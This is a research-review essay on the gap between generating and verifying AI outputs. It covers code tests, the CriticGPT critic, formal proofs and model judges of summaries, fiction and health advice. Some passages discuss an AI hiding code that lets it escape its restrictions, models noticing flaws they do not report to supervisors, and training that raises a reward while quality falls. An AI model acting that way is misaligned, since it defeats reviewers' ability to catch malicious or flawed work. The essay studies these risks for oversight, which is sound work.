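With 100 samples, at least one program is almost certainly correct, but the weaker tests lead to a correct choice only about a third of the time. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 doesn't help, because the number of wrong programs that pass the tests grows in proportion to the number of correct ones. Only better tests or a second kind of verifier can raise the share of correct choices.

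A model could be that second verifier. If it accepted 80% of the correct programs that passed the weaker tests and 40% of the wrong ones, the limit would rise from 34% to 51%. It might do worse in practice, because wrong programs that pass their tests probably have subtler flaws than those that fail.

McAleese and colleagues compared execution with judgement almost directly. They sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard competition problems and used a test suite to find pairs in which one solution passed and the other failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to identify the one that passed, without running the code. They became much less accurate as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic didn't significantly help them.

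McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because it got only one attempt at each critique, whereas finding the solutions had taken many samples. They did not test in any depth whether more computation would help the critic. The comparison also favours execution because the test suite was the reference standard. A wrong program that passed would have counted as correct, and a contractor who spotted its flaw would have lost a point.

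This matters for safety because a supervisor may not be able to run the code. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike argues that evaluation is generally easier than generation, but leaves open whether this holds for code that nobody is allowed to run. If an AI system might have hidden something in a program that lets it escape its restrictions, running the program defeats the purpose of reviewing it. Leike suggests that rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding the hidden flaw. Code seems easy to verify in large part because it can be executed, and a reviewer who can't run it is closer to someone checking a proof written in ordinary language.

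### A critic trained on planted bugs

The critic that found the flaws in the /safedir function was CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues trained in 2024. Developers have since moved on to much stronger models, but the study shows how to create a reference standard for code reviews when there is no test suite. The training had three steps:

1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had found it in a review.
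2. The same contractors compared several critiques of the altered code and rated them for overall quality, whether they mentioned the inserted bug, and other features.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on the overall ratings and used it to train the critic by reinforcement learning.

Contractors also had access to an existing critic while inserting bugs, and were supposed to check that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Because the raters knew what was wrong with the code, they agreed more about which critiques were better than they did for ordinary code, where they often disagreed.

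When the critic was in use, a search procedure built up 28 candidate critiques for each answer. It then chose one by adding the reward model's score to an adjustable bonus for each passage the critique commented on. A larger bonus produced longer critiques.

McAleese and colleagues evaluated CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of other contractors in 63% of comparisons on ChatGPT's own bugs and more than 80% on the inserted ones. The human reviewers caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, even though they reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and the difficulty of some of the bugs. They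 add that some people could surely do better than the models.

Neither set of bugs includes the errors a supervisor worries about most, which are ChatGPT's mistakes that no person has noticed. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more serious, but people had made them, and ChatGPT's own mistakes may look different. The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own, but they were in the data only because a reviewer had already caught them. The errors that CriticGPT found in answers rated flawless, described earlier, partly make up for this omission. Most of those answers weren't code, so the errors also suggest that some of what the critic learned from code was useful elsewhere.

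CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, much more often than people did. In its review of one encryption program, at least one comment described an invented problem. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also produced more false reports and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by changing the bonus for length, but they didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

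When contractors worked in teams with the model, they started with its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The resulting reviews were about as thorough as the model's own and contained fewer invented bugs. But contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people in 60% of comparisons, about the same as the 63% for the model alone. People helped mainly by removing false claims, as they did for the critics in the 2022 study of summaries.

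Michels and colleagues report that, by 2026, models generated code reliably but were still weak at detecting faults. These scores come from different tasks, so they don't show that generation has overtaken verification. A fault-detection test may use bugs chosen for their difficulty, while a code-generation test uses routine requests.

### Flaws that models notice but don't mention

The gap between verdicts and critiques in the 2022 study of summaries might mean that a model can detect flaws it doesn't report. Leike writes that the OpenAI team then looked for other examples, including in a dataset of code made for this purpose, but struggled to find a clean one. Leike found this encouraging, because a large problem should be easier to demonstrate, but worried that the gap on summaries had not shrunk as models got larger.

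Finding no gap is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that models of that period routinely recognised bugs but did not report them. But Leike's account gives no scores or sample sizes, so readers can't tell how large a gap the team could have missed. The result also depends on how well the discriminator was trained, because a poor discriminator produces a small gap even if the model can detect many bugs it doesn't report.

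McAleese and colleagues later found evidence of this problem. They trained discriminators on as much varied data as they could find to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator wasn't enough to extract what a model knows, and left the gap to future work.

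A small average gap can also hide large differences between cases. Suppose a discriminator detects the bugs in 60 of 100 programs, and the same model's critiques also identify the bugs in 60, so the gap is zero. If the two sets overlap only by chance, they have about 36 programs in common. That leaves about 24 programs whose bugs the discriminator detects but the critiques miss. A supervisor would want to know about those programs, and the average gap doesn't reveal them.

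Finally, a small gap could mean that the discriminator and the critic miss the same flaws. If neither detects that /safedir-private will pass the check, the program adds nothing to the gap, even though the flaw remains. The result also came from models with no apparent reason to hide anything, so it is weak evidence about a model that is trying to get a malicious program past its reviewers.

### Tests compared with maintainers' decisions

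Open-source software allows a more direct comparison between the part of the work that tests can check and the work as a whole. The maintainers responsible for a project review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the code, so researchers can have a test suite and a maintainer judge the same AI-written change.

In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large projects. The agent passed all the tests written for a task about 38% of the time. It couldn't see the tests, so it couldn't tailor its code to them. METR staff reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

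Only four of those 15 had passed their tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly despite passing. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, whereas the original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to complete the tasks from scratch.

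Apart from failures of the main function, these problems were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed. This suggests that passing the tests was a poor guide to the quality of everything else, but four changes are too few to establish that.

METR (2026) followed up with a larger study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. The changes addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects and scored by tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

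METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68% to adjust for inconsistency among reviewers. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the rate at which changes passed the tests, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed.

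The adjustment is exact if maintainers sometimes reject good changes by chance but never accept bad ones. If they also accept some bad ones, the adjusted score makes the models look better than they are. But the models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards.

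Maintainers rejected some changes that had passed the tests because the changes didn't solve the original problem or broke other parts of the program. Better tests could have caught many of these. They rejected others for being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions, which ordinary tests of behaviour don't measure. The 24 points therefore come partly from gaps in the tests and partly from qualities that a maintainer has to judge. Tests can also reject valid changes, but in a small check of 27 issues, METR found only one where this had happened.

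The 2025 study left open whether models were improving as quickly on these less measurable qualities as on passing tests. In the 2026 data, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. METR considers this weak evidence. The difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. In one of the three projects, the acceptance rate seemed to improve faster than test scores. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the results don't show how large the difference is for today's models.

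### When proofs replace tests

A formal proof can make more of a program's behaviour checkable than a test can, because a test tries one input and a proof can cover every input that meets some condition. Someone must first write a specification that states exactly what the program must do. Li and colleagues give the example of a function that receives a list in which one number appears once and all the others appear twice. The specification requires the function to return the number that appears once. It doesn't cover lists in which some number appears three times.

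Li and colleagues trained a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, to write such proofs in Lean, and it succeeded on 62% of 427 tasks. The model breaks each theorem into simpler claims and tests those claims on random inputs before trying to prove them. A single counterexample rules out a claim, so these quick tests keep the model from searching for a proof that doesn't exist. The tasks included the specifications, and Li and colleagues did not study how to turn people's informal wishes into specifications.

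Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger effort with the company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Such work had previously taken experts years, so few projects attempted it.

The specifications came from fuzz tests, which feed a library many semi-random inputs and check for crashes. Claude instead had to prove that no input could cause a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these tests and all inputs under 64 megabytes. Testing could not cover all of those inputs, because the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits.

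The proofs are also far too long for anyone to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts their total length at about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. It adds that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write beyond the memory set aside for them. The libraries containing these bugs had already been through extensive automated testing, so the bugs show what that testing missed.

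The guarantee covers only crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. An assertion is a condition that programmers write into the code and that stops the program if it is false. A library that reads a date and always returns the wrong year could satisfy the theorem, as long as it doesn't crash and no assertion checks the year. The proofs also don't cover parts of a library that the fuzz tests never call, or inputs of 64 megabytes and above.

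They also apply to a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most servers and many personal computers use x86 processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering a complete x86 program, and calls that instruction set notably harder to model. Because the proof is about the final machine code, people don't have to trust the compiler, but they still have to trust that the model matches the real processor and operating system.

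More ambitious specifications can cover what a program is supposed to do. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib conforms to its published standard. The standard gave the prover something independent to check the code against. Most software has no such standard, and a specification written for the purpose can be too weak. For example, a specification might require only that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged would meet this requirement but save no space.

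As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work goes into deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make this argument from their experience at a verification company. They discuss an Anthropic developer who asked Claude to formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but points out that people use "formally verified" to mean many things, and that systems with that label can still have bugs.

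Some of the remaining bugs break rules that nobody wrote down. For example, an online shop might accept a single-use discount code twice. This causes no crash or memory error, so a proof like those for the 123 libraries would not rule it out. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. To flag the discount code, a model has to infer what the shop's owner intended. Anyone can then confirm in a minute that the shop accepts the code twice, but only the owner can say whether that was a mistake.

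## Summaries, fiction and health advice scored by people or models

Only a person or another model can judge which of two short stories is better. As in the babysitting problem, the judge's independent mistakes shrink the measured gap, while mistakes it shares with the verifier inflate it. If the two share a taste, the measured gap can even be sizable when selection is making the answers worse.

### Random errors and shared tastes

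Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers with probability p, and its mistakes have nothing to do with which answer the verifier chose. If the selected answer's true win rate is W, the judge records a win either by being right about a real win or by being wrong about a real loss:

measured win rate = pW + (1 − p)(1 − W) = ½ + (2p − 1)(W − ½)

If a judge is right with probability p, the measured win rate's margin over 50% is the true margin multiplied by 2p − 1. For example, a perfect best-of-2 selector has a true win rate of 75% against an opponent drawn at random from the same two samples. A judge who is right 75% of the time halves that margin, so the measured win rate is 62.5%.

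Researchers can't measure p, the probability that a judge is right, without knowing the right answers, but they can estimate it from how often judges agree. Two judges with independent errors agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². The labelers in the 2022 summarisation study agreed about 75% of the time, which would make each right about 85% of the time. This estimate is too high if the judges tend to make the same mistakes, since shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy.

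Random errors can hide a gap but can't reverse it, and collecting more judgements reduces them. Shared tastes are different. Say story A has a true quality of 0.6 and story B has a true quality of 0.5, but B is written in a style that adds 0.3 to its score with anyone who favours that style. The result of choosing between them depends on who does:

| Verifier favours the style | Judge favours the style | Story chosen | Measured gap | True gap |
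|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | A | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Yes | No | B | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| No | Yes | A | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Yes | Yes | B | +0.10 | −0.05 |

In the last row, the judge scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.8, an average of 0.7, so choosing B seems to raise quality by 0.10. The true average is 0.55, and choosing B lowers quality by 0.05, to 0.5. The biased pair also produces a larger measured gap than the unbiased pair, so a researcher looking for the best verifier would pick the wrong one.

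*Style over Substance?* (2026) describes an experiment in which model reviewers compared rewrites of the same 126 research papers. Five of the reviewers chose versions in fluent, confident English significantly more often than versions in hesitant, non-native English, in one case by a ratio of 9.1 to 1.

### Making summaries harder to judge

Swamy and colleagues tried to change the generation–verification gap on purpose. Their explanation for the success of reinforcement learning is that a judge is simpler to learn than a writer, and they tested it by training models to summarise texts. They used one set of human preferences between pairs of summaries in two ways:

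- Offline training adjusts the generator directly, so that it becomes more likely to write the preferred summaries.
- Online training first fits a reward model to the preferences. The generator then writes 25 new summaries of each text, the reward model ranks them, and the generator trains on the top and bottom ones as a new preferred and rejected pair.

Both methods started from the same model and used the same optimiser, so they differed only in the data that the generator trained on. Online training did better, by 10–12 percentage points of win rate in one series of experiments, although it used no additional human preferences. GPT-4o judged the summaries, so the gain could have come merely from a style that GPT-4o tends to score highly. Swamy and colleagues therefore also scored the models on the training objective, which rewards agreement with the human preferences and penalises departures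 from the starting model. A round of online training improved that score too.

They also found evidence that summaries are fairly easy to judge. A reward model much smaller than the generator chose the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger reward model did no better.

If online training works because judging is simpler than writing, its advantage should disappear on a task where the two are about equally hard. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks. In one, the models wrote two-word summaries, which left very little to search through, and the advantage of online training fell to at most about one percentage point.

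The other task kept the usual summaries but scored them by ROUGE-L, which essentially counts how many of a summary's words appear, in order, in a reference summary written by a person. To predict this score, a reward model would in effect have to have learned the reference summary, and a generator that had learned it could simply reproduce it. Online training brought no improvement on this task. Another round of offline training raised the score slightly, so the models could still improve.

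Both results match the prediction, but the two-word experiment is weaker evidence. GPT-4o wrote the candidate summaries, ranked them for training and judged the outcome, and two-word summaries may leave less room for any method to improve. In the ROUGE-L experiment, a formula computes the score, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

That makes ROUGE-L a checker. Online training helped on ordinary summaries, which only people or models could judge, but not on the task scored by ROUGE-L. This difference seems to have depended on whether the model could learn to predict the score from the text it was given. However, the experiments measured the benefit of a training method, not how much selection improves a model's answers.

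### Fiction chosen by the model that wrote it

Motwani and colleagues measured how selection affects short fiction. A Qwen3 model wrote N stories for the same prompt, compared every pair and kept the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen story with other stories for that prompt, and the study treated its judgments as correct.

Selection helped at N = 2 and helped more as N grew. At every N, the gap was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one. Motwani and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with model size, though two models from one family are weak evidence of a trend.

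For N = 2, they show that the gap equals the average difference in quality between two of the generator's answers, multiplied by how far the verifier's chance of picking the better one exceeds one half. That chance is averaged with more weight on pairs that differ more. If two stories differ by 0.2 on average and the verifier picks the better one 70% of the time regardless of the difference, the gap is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. For stories A and B above, the difference is 0.1 and the biased verifier never picks the better one, so the gap is 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.05.

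A larger model could therefore have a larger gap because its stories vary more in quality, because it judges them better, or both. The best-of-N results don't separate these possibilities. They also don't rule out that Qwen3 and GPT-5.2 rate the same style highly, even though they come from different companies. If they do, a larger N gives Qwen3 more chances to find a story in that style, and the measured gap would grow with N, as it did.

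### A reward that rises while the stories stop improving

Developers can also use a model's judgements as a reward for training. In one of Motwani and colleagues' runs, a judge scored every story from 0 to 1 against a fixed rubric, a list of criteria such as a coherent plot and believable characters. The reward rose steadily to near its maximum. But the stories' win rate against the original model's, again judged by GPT-5.2, fluctuated and stopped improving after a few hundred steps.

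The trained model's stories also repeated phrases more often than the original model's, and some contained stray characters. The opening of one story has a string of symbols where it should say how long a journalist has covered small-town oddities.

In a further experiment, Motwani and colleagues trained several story-writing models for 200 steps, each rewarded on a single criterion. Performance on the criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. A model rewarded for plot coherence, for example, may at first improve its score most easily by writing better stories, but later it can gain more by sacrificing qualities that the criterion leaves out.

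Motwani and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that a small training step towards the judge's preferences improves average quality in proportion to the current gap. The proof covers only that step, and further training can shrink the gap to zero or make it negative.

Their own method tries to prevent this by adding criteria during training. It starts with one and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13, with half the weight always on the newest. A frozen copy of the original model compares the stories in pairs instead of giving them marks, so it has to pick one even when both might have got full marks. With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 73.9% against its original version, compared with 57.5% for training on the fixed rubric.

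Those two figures come from GPT-5.2, but Motwani and colleagues also had three professional annotators each compare 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote which. The annotators preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons, so two annotators agreed about 80% of the time on average. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, each annotator was right about 89% of the time, and the win rate without those errors would be about 76%.

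This is good evidence that training a small model on its own judgements can produce stories that people prefer. Some human knowledge still went into the training, because people wrote the 13 criteria. The annotators compared the trained model only with the original, so the claim that changing the criteria works better than a fixed rubric depends on model judges.

Three of them, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek V3.2, supported that claim on another fiction benchmark, but their verdicts depended on how the question was asked. Claude chose the trained model's stories over the original's in 59% of direct comparisons. When it scored the stories one at a time, it gave the trained model a slightly lower average, 40.0 out of 100 against the original's 40.8.

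### Health advice

Motwani and colleagues also applied their method to HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations in which each question has its own criteria for a good answer. They trained the model on 13 general criteria, such as factual correctness and recognising an emergency. Its score rose by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% when it was trained on a fixed rubric. On a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had validated, the gains were 25.4% and 7.5% respectively.

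Comparing answers in pairs mattered much less for health advice than for fiction. When the judge marked each answer separately instead, the gain on HealthBench fell only from 14.6% to 13.4%, while the win rate on fiction fell from 73.9% to 55.7%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to verify. A judge can check whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects without seeing a second answer, but it is harder to mark a plot on its own.

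The general criteria came partly from HealthBench's lists, so the model was trained and tested on some of the same ideas about what makes a good answer. If those lists reward thoroughness too much, a model could score higher while giving worse advice, for example by overwhelming worried patients with rare side effects. Nobody tested this by having doctors or patients compare the answers, the way annotators compared the fiction.

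The results on summaries, fiction and health advice rest on quite different judges:

| Result | What settled it |
|---|---|
| Online training produced better summaries (Swamy and colleagues) | GPT-4o, with support from a score based on human preferences |
| Its advantage nearly vanished for two-word summaries | GPT-4o, which also supplied the training preferences |
| Its advantage vanished under ROUGE-L | A formula and a summary written by a person |
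| Models chose their better stories, the larger model more successfully (Motwani and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 |
| Win rates stalled under a fixed rubric | GPT-5.2 |
| Changing criteria worked better than a fixed rubric on fiction | Three model judges |
| The trained model's stories won 70.5% of comparisons | Three professional annotators |
| Training improved health advice | A model judge applying written criteria, which medical professionals had validated for one subset |

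### How well model judges agree with experts

Most of these results are only as reliable as the model judge, and model judges agree best with experts when an expert has already decided what to look for. For *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several models checked answers to 101 professional tasks against criteria written by experts. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.59 between the two experts and 0.60 between the best models and the experts.

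A model can judge summaries better than ordinary human annotators. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4o and human annotators answered three yes/no questions about each of 522 summaries of customer-support conversations, including whether the summary covered the customer's problem. On almost every measure, GPT-4o's answers matched those of an expert auditor better than the annotators' majority vote did.

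But written criteria don't guarantee a good judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded models' answers to the written part of a Polish legal exam, with access to both the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis. Its marks for style and language were broadly similar to the exam committee's, but it overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee noted. It also gave every answer a higher mark than the committee did. It failed to separate much better answers from much worse ones, which is a more serious problem when the marks are used to select answers.

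How much judges of summaries agree depends on which quality they are rating. According to *Rating Roulette* (2025), agreement among experts who rated news summaries was 0.80 on whether a summary was consistent with its source, where 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.40 on whether it had picked the relevant points. The best model judge's agreement with the experts was 0.73 on consistency, but on fluency, agreement between models and experts was low and sometimes worse than chance. Crowd workers' agreement with the experts never exceeded 0.25, so replacing a model judge with untrained people may not bring the ratings closer to expert opinion.

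Long reports are hard for experts to judge too. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed on which report was better 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time and with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another if it makes fewer random errors than they do. If all errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, 58% agreement between experts means that each is right about 70% of the time. GPT-5.5 would then have to be right about 95% of the time to agree with them in 68% of cases. With only ten pairs, however, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's 68% agreement runs from 54% to 80%. At the lower end, GPT-5.5 would be right about 60% of the time, less often than a single expert.

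*BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark of legal writing, dealt with such disagreement by having one of its authors score the ratings. On one task, the author gave the model judge's ratings an average of 4.9 and the human assessors' ratings between 3.1 and 4.3. This suggests the model judge was reliable, but it uses one person's legal opinion as the standard for all the others.

Models and people agree least about creative writing. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a test from 1,800 pairs of model-written texts, including poems, scripts and advertisements. They removed texts with obvious errors and pairs with large differences in length, and kept only pairs on which at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text. The 14 general-purpose models they tested picked that text 53.9% of the time on average, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Standard reward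 models, which give a score without reasoning, averaged 52.7%.

One reward model that reasons before it decides scored 81.8% on the English pairs, but two others of the same type scored only 57% and 63%. General-purpose models that reason at length had no consistent advantage over the rest. Ying and colleagues also report large differences between genres, with OpenAI's o3 scoring 72% on English poetry and 22% on scripts. Judging by the published percentages, there were probably only about 23 English scripts, so the exact figures for single genres are unreliable.

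A judge with 53.9% accuracy would be nearly useless as a reference standard. The factor 2p − 1 is about 0.08, so the 25-point margin of a perfect best-of-2 selector would shrink to 2 points, and an experiment would need about 2,500 comparisons to distinguish that margin from chance. Ying and colleagues made their test hard by removing the obvious differences, and many pairs of stories are easier to tell apart. Newer judges such as GPT-5.2 may also do better. The results still show that a judge's success at spotting errors is a poor guide to how well it judges literary quality.

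### Models that write better than they judge

A model can write stories that people enjoy and still be a poor judge of stories. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories by people and 100 by five models, and had people and a model rate them without knowing who wrote them. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave the human stories 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model gave every AI story a 5.

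If a verifier gives every candidate full marks, best-of-N becomes a random choice and the gap is zero, however much the stories differ. The judge spread its scores more widely for the human stories, but those scores still matched people's ratings poorly. The rank correlation was almost zero for surprise, 0.23 for creativity and highest for elaboration, at 0.31, perhaps because a judge can detect detail without assessing what it adds to the story. Tutone and colleagues used ratings, so their results don't show how well the judge would have compared stories in pairs.

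Preference for AI-written text extends to technical writing and to much newer models. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed a section from published research papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write a replacement. As judges, the same two models preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5–84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When a model first wrote a rubric for the section and the judge scored both versions against it, the replacement scored higher every time.

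Li and colleagues trace much of this to what the rubrics reward. A typical rubric listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention, so a section that restated the whole paper scored well, while one whose human author had deliberately left most of that out lost marks. They then had a model revise the instructions for writing rubrics over several rounds to raise the human originals' scores relative to those of the model-written sections. The new rubrics gave credit for economy and careful selection. On held-out papers, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for model-written ones.

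This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train models on expert taste without paying experts to rate thousands of texts. But it assumes that the published sections were better, and there were only five held-out papers. The rubrics might also be detecting human authorship instead of quality. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), a tool for detecting AI-written text was nearly perfect at choosing the better text when a person had written one and a model the other, but close to random on other pairs. A useful test would be whether Li and colleagues' rubrics match experts' rankings when both sections are by people or both are by the same model.

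Model judges do sometimes prefer human writing. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five models judged their own summaries, each other's and human ones, with precautions against known biases. All five favoured the human summaries for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, as human raters did. The model-written summaries were polished but left out more of the important information. Models may judge summaries better than stories because a story has no source to compare it with.

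West, Lu and colleagues argued in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2024) that models are often better at producing answers than at understanding them. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing the right one from a list. When GPT-4 had to pick the correct summary of a news article, it chose correctly 100% of the time when the wrong summaries were obviously off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases.

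These comparisons measure models against people, so they don't show that a model makes its own answers worse by selecting among them. A judge that wrongly ranks every AI story above every human one could still rank the AI stories correctly against each other, and best-of-N uses only that ranking. West and colleagues' result is more worrying for a supervisor, who has to catch summaries that are subtly wrong rather than off topic.

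## Whether training on checkable tasks improves open-ended work and its evaluation

Developers can train a model on mathematics and code with an automatic checker, without paying human judges. If that training also improved summaries, stories and advice, the lack of a checker for them would matter less. The model might write better answers on these open-ended tasks, which would narrow the generation–verification gap, or it might judge answers more accurately, which would widen it.

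Suppose half of a model's summaries are good, and that, as a verifier, the model accepts 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Filtering then raises the share of good summaries from 50% to 66.7%. The table shows how the gap changes if training on mathematics improves the writing, the judging or both, assuming that the model still accepts 80% of good summaries:

| What improves | Good summaries before filtering | Bad summaries accepted | Good summaries after filtering | Gap (points) |
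|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 40% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| Judging only | 50% | 20% | 80.0% | 30.0 |
| Both | 75% | 20% | 92.3% | 17.3 |
| Writing only | 75% | 40% | 85.7% | 10.7 |
| Writing only, and the remaining flaws are more convincing | 75% | 80% | 75.0% | 0 |

If only the writing improves, the gap narrows because of the ceiling effect described earlier, even though the verifier is as good as before. In the last row, the summaries are better on average, but the verifier has become useless because it accepts bad summaries as readily as good ones. Zhou and colleagues found a milder version of this in mathematics, where verifiers detected fewer of the errors made by stronger generators.

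### Separating the prompts from the reward

A model trained on mathematics and a model trained on conversation usually differ in both their prompts and their rewards, so comparing them doesn't show which one matters. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, and gave each run 5,000 prompts and the same reinforcement learning procedure. They used three sets of prompts:

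- Maths: competition problems with known answers.
- Web: questions with known answers from many subjects, mostly in science and engineering.
- Chat: open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

For the maths and web prompts, the reward came from either a checker or a reward model. The checker compared the final answer with the known one, using a small model for web questions. The reward model scored the whole response without seeing the known answer. Chat prompts have no known answers, so only the reward model could score them.

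Yin and colleagues then tested the models on mathematics, code and two benchmarks of open-ended requests. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for length. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison with an older version of GPT-4. Another model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, was the judge for both.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
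|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

All five kinds of training led to similar scores in mathematics, but scores on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 29.9 to 61.2. Replacing the checker with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with maths prompts, but 12.7 with web prompts. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward matters mainly when responses can differ in more than their final answers, and solutions to a competition problem are less able to differ in this way than explanations of a business question.

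Transfer in the other direction, from chat to maths, was stronger. Training on chat prompts improved MATH500 scores almost as much as training on maths problems did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Training on maths problems with a checker was still slightly better for the hardest competition questions.

### How much of the transfer was better writing

Training on mathematics with a checker also improved chat performance. It raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 29.9, which is 45% of the improvement from training on chat prompts. On Arena-Hard, the share was 71%. But the AlpacaEval 2 score soon levelled off, rising only from 27.2 after five passes through the maths problems to 29.9 after fifteen, while the chat run's score rose from 42.4 to 61.2 over the same period. A lack of data doesn't seem to be the reason, because General-Reasoner-4B,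 which was trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3.

Some of the early improvement probably had little to do with writing quality, because a model can gain a lot on these benchmarks just by answering the question and then stopping. The base model hadn't learned to follow instructions, and 25.6% of its Arena-Hard responses ran on until they hit the length limit. After training on maths problems with a checker, 3.2% did.

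A second experiment supports this explanation. Yin and colleagues repeated the training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Training on maths problems with a checker raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Training on chat prompts with the reward model raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. The result isn't conclusive, because Llama also improved less at mathematics, from 43.6 to 46.8 on MATH500, so there was less improvement to carry over to chat.

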